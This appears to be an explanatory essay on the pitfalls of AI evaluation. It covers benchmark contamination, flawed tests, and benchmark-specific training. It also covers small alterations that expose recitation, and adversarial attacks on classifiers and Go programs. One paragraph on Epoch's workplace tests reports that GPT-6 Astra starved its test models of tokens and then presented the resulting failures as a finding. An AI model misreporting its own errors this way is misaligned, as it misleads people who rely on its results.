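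OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies about every problem, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used a further model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how many they had seen or how much this raised their scores.

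The faulty tests lowered scores instead. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, had estimated only 5% to 10%. A model that had not already seen the solutions would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. At that level, further gains could easily come from remembering the solutions.

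OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. This was possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Landgrebe and Smith contrast the early score of about 23% with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they allow that the newer tasks are harder. The later rise makes this contrast much weaker evidence that models cannot cope with unfamiliar code.

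Testing a model on new items can show how much its results depend on having seen the old ones. Epoch AI tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a nearly decade-old strategy game that people have discussed at length online. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the highest difficulty. When Epoch AI tried the sequel, which came out in 2026, Astra won 35%. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, and the best human players win about 95% of games there, against 85% in the original. Still, a model that had only memorised advice about the old game should have done badly at the new one.

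New tasks gave a less encouraging result for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, reports five models' scores on the public tasks and on its own extended version. All five scored 13 to 27 percentage points lower on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks (78.6%) and the highest on Mercor's (65.3%), while Grok 4.6 fell from first place (86.0%) to third (61.8%). Harder tasks could explain the general fall, as they did for the rebuilt ImageNet, but they less easily explain the change in order. Some models may have been better prepared for the public tasks than others.

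### Training for one coding benchmark

Developers can also raise a score without leaked answers, by training a model on tasks of the same type as those in the benchmark. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such training makes models better at programming in general. It compares seven publicly available models, which developers had trained on records of an AI agent fixing software problems, each with the model it was made from.

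Shibaev and colleagues took new tasks from Django, the web software that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write the body of a method (a named block of code) from its description, finish a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one. Each type of task had 359 test items. If the training had improved general skill, it should have helped on these tasks, because they came from a familiar project. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points.

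| Model after training | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
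| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

All seven models improved a lot on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 other scores went down. Six of the seven got slightly better at writing methods, which may be a small case of real transfer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model had only one attempt per item and a score near 60% on 359 items has a margin of error of about 5 points. Four of the six gains are also measured against a single score from the same original model.

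Shibaev and colleagues then trained two models on each of the three Django tasks. Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on. Of the 18 scores on other tasks, 13 fell.

Some of the losses may come from the setting rather than the task. The seven public models had learned to work as agents that search files and run commands over many steps, but the new tests required an answer to a single prompt. Two models sometimes failed to use the required format, and the scores of one of them, SWE-agent-LM-7B, collapsed. The others mostly used it and still showed no general improvement. All of these models are fairly small, and the results may not hold for the largest ones, which developers train on a much wider range of tasks.

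Larger differences between models did carry over. Before any extra training, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder beat the 7-billion-parameter version on all five tests. But Qwen3-32B, a newer general model, scored 23% on SWE-bench Verified against 7% for the larger Qwen2.5-Coder, yet did worse at completing methods, with 43.5% against the older model's 60.2%. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones. They warn against using it to choose between models with similar scores, or to judge a model trained for that benchmark. Such training moves a model off the line that Miller and colleagues described, because it raises the test score without much changing the model's other programming abilities.

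### From benchmarks to paid work

A claim that a model "can do professional work" could rest on any of three benchmarks that imitate paid work, and models score very differently on them. In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Epoch AI. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that take a person seven hours on average, and it supplies only the information needed. APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes the relevant facts with a large amount of other material. Its makers also chose tasks that models did poorly on. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as product design and video editing, that took people 29 hours on average.

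Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the Remote Labor Index counts a project as automated when human judges rate the model's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Decoder reports that the best result rose from 2.5% when the benchmark began to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5. The models that were pulling ahead on other tests were therefore also improving on these projects, from a much lower starting point.

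A pilot experiment also provides some direct evidence that newer models make people more productive. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because the assignment was random, the model probably caused the difference, but the experiment covered only one task, with a result that is easy to measure.

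In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart say that each model got its own workspace and roughly the background information that a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without help. Staff then graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

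Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean that 65% of the work was usable. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about what the models could do. A model could not make this mistake on a benchmark that specifies the experiment in advance.

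*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including two newer ones that led Epoch's index of benchmark results. None met Epoch's standard for employees, so even the best benchmark results did not mean a model could do this work as well as the staff.

These results also depend on which tasks Epoch keeps. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, its scores will cover only work that models still get wrong.

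## Small alterations that turn a success into a failure

Epoch's tasks differ from those in a benchmark in so many ways that a low score on them has many possible causes. A more controlled approach is to take an item that a model gets right, alter one detail and see whether the model still succeeds. Researchers who find that it fails often reason as follows:

1. A system with the capability would still succeed after this alteration.
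2. The model failed after it.
3. So the model lacks the capability, and its earlier success had some other source, such as a memorised answer.

If a capable model would pass a slightly altered test item, then a model that fails it lacks the capability. This argument resembles Harding and Sharadin's test, in which a model's output should change only when the input changes in a way that matters to the task. The argument is valid, but its first premise is seldom true without exception, because capable models also make mistakes. Suppose a model that relies on memorised answers would fail the altered item 95% of the time. If a capable model would fail it 5% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds in favour of memorisation by 19. If a capable model would fail it 60% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6.

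### A bag of popcorn with the wrong label

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief tasks. In one, an experimenter shows a child that a crayon box holds sweets and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. A child who answers "crayons" has distinguished the other person's belief from what the child knows to be true.

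The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written versions of these tasks to language models. For his 2024 study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

In an earlier version of the work, one story was about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see inside and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Once the story said that Sam had opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John would look in the basket.

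*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered these two stories so that the character no longer had any reason to hold the false belief. The table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer when asked what the character believes.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
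| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her that the bag contains popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | The first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | The first container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | The first container | 97% |
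| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The first container | 99% |

Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 had probably not developed a theory of mind. The last alteration is perhaps the most informative, because it adds almost nothing to the story. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for both men, as a model would if it had learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

GPT-3.5 did get the transparent bag right when the prompt was about what Sam loves eating rather than what she believes, giving popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported a failure here, but Ullman later found that the prompt had contained a double space before "Sam finds the bag", which was enough to make "chocolate" the likelier word. Because an extra space can change the answer, this result is poor evidence for or against a theory of mind.

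Some of the altered stories are also less clear than they look. After Mark's phone call, John knows of the plan to move the cat, yet the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader could take that to mean John is unsure whether Mark moved the cat.

### Should a few failures outweigh many successes?

Ullman expected the objection that the successes far outnumbered these few failures, and answered it with an analogy. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 multiplication questions like 5 × 5 and then fails on 213 × 261. Its average score is above 99%. But a machine that had learned a general method of multiplying would have got the larger multiplication right too, so the one failure is better evidence of what the machine has learned than the 100 successes are.

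Kosinski replied that Ullman had taken two of the 40 tasks and written eight stories that a model failed. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's argument that a few failures cannot prove that the model solves no such tasks, and do not show what share of them it solves.

Ullman chose the stories to make the model fail, so they don't measure how often it succeeds. But Ullman was asking how the model succeeds, and more tasks of the original kind would not have answered that. A model that always names whatever is on the label would pass every story in which the label misleads someone, so only a story in which the label misleads nobody can expose it. Kosinski's published study included control trials meant to rule out simple rules of this kind. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*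 and ask for further tests of alternatives such as associative learning.

The multiplication analogy works because the numbers in 213 × 261 are obviously larger than those in 5 × 5, so the failure suggests that the machine will also fail on other large numbers. A failure that nobody can connect to other inputs might be a slip, but Shapira and colleagues later made that connection by applying Ullman's alterations systematically to Kosinski's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the transparent-container versions right.

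Ullman also argued that doubt would still be reasonable even if later models passed all these tests. People judge whether someone has a mind partly by the process behind the behaviour, and developers may train on alterations once they are public. Passing the tests therefore hardly counts in a model's favour, although failing them counts against it. That is fair for published stories, but passing on new stories should count in a model's favour too.

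### Which inference did the models miss?

To answer the transparent-container question correctly, a reader must infer that people can see into the container, that someone who reads the label also looks at the container, and that someone who looks at the contents recognises them. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) added sentences stating these inferences one at a time to see at what point the models answered correctly again.

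The test used 14 stories. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered every version of each story 20 times. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Change to the story about the transparent container | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 22% | 20% |
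| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| After reading the label, she looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| After reading the label, she looks and recognises what it says | Not tested | 27% |
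| After reading the label, she looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

*Understanding Large Language Models* points out that models that learn only from text have never seen a transparent bag. But explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so ignorance of the word was probably not the main problem. The large improvement came when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents.

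The last two rows are controls. The added sentence puts more words between the label and the question, which might make a model less likely to repeat the label. It also mentions Anna's mental state, which might prompt the model to account for her beliefs. The controls share these features without giving the key information, and they helped GPT-4 much less. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the stories to ones in its training data, since the version it solved is no closer to Kosinski's originals than the versions it failed. They also consider its grasp of other minds less robust than a person's.

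The added sentence makes the 90% easier to reach. It states that Anna recognised the ice cream, so the model no longer has to work out what she believes from what she can see. It only has to infer that someone delighted by ice cream probably loves it. GPT-4 could therefore use a belief it had been given, but often failed to work the belief out. Whether that counts as lacking a theory of mind depends on how one defines the term. Pi and colleagues regard the missing inferences as arguably crucial parts of it, in which case a weaker form of Ullman's conclusion would hold. Someone who sees them as ordinary knowledge about containers will say that the alteration added a second task.

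Pi and colleagues note that human participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) also did relatively poorly when the containers were transparent. That weakens the first premise, because nobody concludes that these people lack a theory of mind.

The same study, which compared models with 1,907 people, shows that follow-up tests can explain a failure as well as a success. Llama 2 did better than people at detecting faux pas, remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, they found that this advantage was illusory and may have come from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT models did badly on the original test, but mainly because they tended not to commit to a conclusion they were able to draw.

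### Newer models on the altered stories

Newer models do much better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ordinary tasks. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the place where a character falsely believed an object was, whatever names, colours and objects the story used. GPT-4o mini assigned that place between 12% and 35%.

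*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a version of the task that guards against one of the shortcuts Ullman suspected, which is to always assume that the other person is mistaken. A model has to choose an action that depends on whether a teammate's belief about a container's contents is true or false. Sometimes the belief is true, because nobody swapped the contents while the teammate was out or because someone swapped them back. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance without written reasoning, but the best models were nearly perfect with it.

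Ullman's stories are now a poor test, because they may be in the training data. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore introduces two new stories for each of seven of the eight alterations, and tests GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning on them. Claude with reasoning got full marks on all ten stories about misleading labels or trusted messages. Without reasoning, it got half marks on six of them. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude first answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

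The other four stories were about transparent containers, or about an object placed on top of something instead of inside it. All five systems scored zero on these, except that GPT-5 got half marks on two. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room, although the answer looks recited.

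The failures may also come from the wording. In Ullman's version, the question is where John "will look for" the cat, which suggests that he hasn't already seen it. When every model fails the same four stories, a tester should find out how people answer them before drawing conclusions about the models.

Even when a model passes a test without using the ability the test was meant to measure, the method it uses may still generalise. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside Qwen2.5-14B to see how it solves false-belief tasks. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, as an out-of-date photograph does. This mechanism is not specific to minds, though the model may have others that are. It is also not a memorised answer, and it could work for many stories that nobody has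 tried.

### New names and numbers in school mathematics

The first premise looks much safer in mathematics, because a child who can work out how many trees some workers planted can do it again with different numbers. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems, so a model may have seen the answers in training. To check for this, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 of the problems into templates and fills each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that scores fell on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

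Długosz and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on 20 of these models, all with downloadable weights. Nineteen scored lower on the new versions, and the average score across all 20 fell by about 5 percentage points. Only eight of the changes were statistically significant. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if the alterations had no effect. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 had a significant change, falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

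The other falls may still be real, because a test based on 100 original problems can easily miss a real fall of 5 points. Nineteen falls out of 20 would be very unlikely if each model independently had an even chance of scoring lower, but all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

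The originals were easier in at least one way. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers. They measured the load on a model's arithmetic by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem:

γ = the sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the text

A problem with the numbers 15 and 21 has a load of 2.5, and one with 150 and 210 has a load of 4.5. For phi-2, each extra unit of load, roughly one more digit, reduced the odds of a right answer by 24%. Four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant after adjusting for number size.

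Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. Such mistakes are not evidence against the claim that a model can work out which steps a problem needs, but whatever their cause, they matter to a shopkeeper who relies on the final total.

Every prompt in the test begins with eight worked examples. By rewriting these, Długosz and colleagues looked for the cause of the fall in each of the eight models. When the examples showed phi-2 how to write a short program, which a computer then ran, its score no longer fell, going from 63.0% on the originals to 66.6% on the variants. That points to arithmetic. For gemma-2b, the fall remained after a simple rewording but disappeared when the examples first listed each quantity and what it referred to, as if the model had been losing track of which number belonged to what. (It also solved only 12% of the originals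 in that format, so it had little left to lose.)

With gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, any rewriting of the examples removed the significant fall, and number size did not explain the fall. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two models' results only by patterns learned from the training data, which is close to what the original study had suggested for all the models. Llama-3-8B often returned nothing when the examples used an unfamiliar layout, and its score on the originals dropped from 55% to 21% or lower. Długosz and colleagues present all these causes as hypotheses that still need to be checked by looking inside the models.

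The re-analysis leaves out the original study's four proprietary models, all from OpenAI, and the versions of the problems that were harder or contained irrelevant clauses. It therefore doesn't test whether irrelevant information misleads models. All 20 models it covers are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters.

### Classic problems with one condition changed

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced another benchmark, RoR-Bench, which changes a condition in a familiar problem so that it needs a different method. Yan, Xu and colleagues excluded alterations that only changed the numbers, because they thought models already handled those well. In one original problem, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 km/h. It covers 144 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the altered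 version, the boat drifts downstream for those 8 hours, so it covers only 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both.

The benchmark has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, and each model attempted every problem five times. These are the average scores of four leading models of the time:

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
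| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% |

Scores fell by an average of 52 points across all the models, partly because the researchers chose only original problems that leading models could already solve. Models did especially badly on 32 altered problems that have no solution. DeepSeek-R1 recognised that these were unsolvable only 3% of the time, and o1 14%.

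Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 well-known logic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. Models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped here, since o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. In RoR-Bench, however, models that reasoned at length did no better on the altered problems than those that didn't.

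All these models are from 2024 and 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some idea of how the models of late 2026 handle small alterations. For most easy tasks, the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all four versions right on every attempt. But the four versions of a task need the same method and don't start from a famous puzzle, so they are a weaker test of whether a model recites known solutions.

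### Four explanations of a fall in score

A score could fall after an alteration because the model repeated a memorised answer, because the altered item is harder, because its wording is ambiguous, or by chance, and each explanation needs its own control.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Use the changed condition in a new problem that resembles no famous one | The model solves the new problem, but on the altered item it gives the original's answer |
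| Harder item | Match the difficulty of the two items, or supply the extra step | The gap closes |
| Ambiguous item | Give the item to people, and make the wording clearer | People disagree about the answer, or the gap closes |
| Chance | Repeat each item, and alter many different items | The gap falls within the margin of error |

Chance can explain little of the drop in accuracy on RoR-Bench. Given five attempts at each problem, o1 answered 94% of the originals correctly at least once, but only 43% of the altered versions.

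Ambiguity is harder to rule out, because models might take the changed word for a typing error and answer the usual question. To test this, Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problems contained no mistakes and that the model should read them literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but across all the models, scores on the altered problems still averaged 47 points below scores on the originals. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model became too strict. For example, when one problem asked whether a game was fair, it replied that "fair" had not been defined.

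At least one altered problem seems to have a faulty answer key. In the original, four people share one swimming ring and must all cross a river within 17 minutes, which they can do by carrying the ring back and forth. The altered version adds that three of them can swim without it, so they can all cross in 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues treat the old solution as a mistake, although the altered problem still asks how everyone can cross within 17 minutes, and the old solution takes exactly 17 and breaks none of the new rules. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked for cases like this and reworded a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended answer that was logically valid.

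The boat problem is much better evidence of recitation, because the altered version needs no harder arithmetic than the original and o1's wrong answer was the right answer to the original. But this doesn't show that o1 lacked the capability. It failed when the boat was described as "drifting" and when it was described as "floating", but it detected the change when Yan and colleagues used both words. It may have been able to solve the altered problem all along and only missed that the problem was different. For the same reason, a model that recites the answer to a famous problem may also be able to work it out. A tester can check by pointing out the changed condition and asking again.

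## Inputs chosen because the system fails on them

Ullman made GPT-3.5 fail with eight stories altered by hand. A computer can search millions of inputs for ones that make a system fail. How much such a failure matters depends on whether a failing input exists, how common such inputs are in the target domain, and whether anyone will look for them.

An average-case claim is about how often a system succeeds across its target domain, so a very rare failure hardly affects it. A worst-case claim is that the system succeeds on every input in some set, and a single failing input refutes it.

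### One failure in a million

Suppose the model in a shop's till gets 100 of the 100 million sums wrong, and always the same 100. A tester who tries 10,000 random sums has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If the shop rings up 1,000 random sums a day, it will get one wrong total about every three years.

A dishonest customer with a copy of the model could try ten random sums a second and would find one it gets wrong after about 28 hours on average. The customer could then buy the two items whose prices make up that sum on every visit, and the till would get the total wrong each time, even though the model is right 99.9999% of the time for ordinary customers. The zero-failure bound holds only for inputs drawn at random, so it doesn't limit how often this customer's totals are wrong.

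Trying sums at random is also a slow way to find failures. A searcher who can tell which changes bring the system closer to a mistake may easily find failures that are far too rare to turn up in random testing.

### Small changes to the pixels of a photograph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often very slightly, to make a system get it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs with computed changes to their pixels. A person may not notice any difference, but an image classifier that recognised the original misclassifies the changed version. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that even classifiers that match or surpass people in some settings have this weakness.

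A simplified classifier shows why computed changes work when random ones do not. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. If someone changes every number by ε, the total moves by

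ε × the sum of |wᵢ|, if every change pushes the total the same way

about ε × √(the sum of wᵢ²), if each change goes up or down at random

Suppose an image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one photograph, the total is 40. Raising or lowering every pixel value by 3 at random typically moves the total by about 0.1, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. If the direction of each change is instead chosen to lower the total, the total falls by about 45 and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Testing with random noise would not find this failure, even though each pixel value has changed by only about 1% of the brightness scale.

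Real classifiers are more complicated, but over such small distances they often behave roughly like this one. Someone with access to the network can calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add changed images with the right labels to the training data. Wang and colleagues describe it as somewhat effective and computationally demanding.

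### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested whether systems have these weaknesses only because they are not yet good enough at their task. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses a move by using a neural network to judge positions and looking ahead through possible moves. Programmers measure this look-ahead in visits, which are roughly the positions KataGo examines before each move.

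Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not learn from the games. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, by getting it to end the game early under a scoring rule designed for computers. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

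The new adversary coaxed KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo usually gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning, and it often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. The trick also worked on KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 100% of 1,000 |
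| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour for each move. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs on which it had never trained. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and could win even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the trick against several more programs.

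KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary play tested KataGo in many games, but players deliberately set up a ring in few of them.

### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the trick and won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

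Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The team then trained a fresh adversary against each defended program.

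| Defence | Games won by the new adversary, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries in the table used some form of the ring. After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary, but a small change to the stones inside the ring defeated it again. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle its training examples without learning the general idea that a ring can be surrounded.

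The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round program. It won 81% of its games when that program used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them in the nine rounds.

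### Does KataGo play Go at a superhuman level?

People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether KataGo is superhuman. Those who say it is can argue that playing strength has always meant results against opponents who are trying to play well, and KataGo beats the best of them. The adversary cannot beat an amateur, so its wins against KataGo are no sign of skill at Go. No human champion has had to face an opponent who practised for months against an unchanging copy of them. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weak spots somewhere because nobody can calculate perfect play, and that reasoning implies that people have them too.

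On the other side, a Go opponent may make any legal move, so playing well includes coping with someone who looks for weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues cite a LessWrong forum discussion titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", which points out that strong human players beat the strongest programs. The comparison with a human champion is also flawed, because a champion who lost a ring of stones this way would see what had happened and avoid it in the next game, whereas KataGo would keep losing to the same trick until its developers retrained it.

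The first argument supports the average-case claim that KataGo usually beats opponents who do not know the trick. That claim is true, and it is enough for someone who wants a practice partner. The second argument refutes the worst-case claim that KataGo beats every human opponent, at least for the versions that the researchers tested. Anyone who bets on KataGo against all comers relies on this worst-case claim.

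### Certificates that cover untried inputs

For some systems, it is possible to prove that no failure exists within a stated distance of a tried input. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. In the simplified classifier, changing every number by up to 2 can lower the total by at most 150,528 × 2 × 0.0001, or about 30. The total for the cat photograph was 40, so it stays above zero and the classifier answers "cat" for every image within that distance. The proof covers more than 10^70,000 images without testing any of them.

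Proofs about real networks are harder. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If a unit's input could fall on either side of zero within the allowed distance, a verifier, the program that checks the network, may have to consider both cases. Thirty such units can give more than a billion combinations. A complete verifier settles every case but becomes too slow for large networks. An incomplete verifier uses simpler, looser bounds. Any certificate it issues is valid, but a network it cannot certify may still be robust.

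*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns against the common shortcut of concluding that a network is robust because a search for adversarial examples found none. The search may have missed them, just as years of ordinary games did not expose KataGo's weakness.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports the latest round of a contest between verifiers. Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so researchers test them too. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), for example, tests them on cases already proved to be robust.

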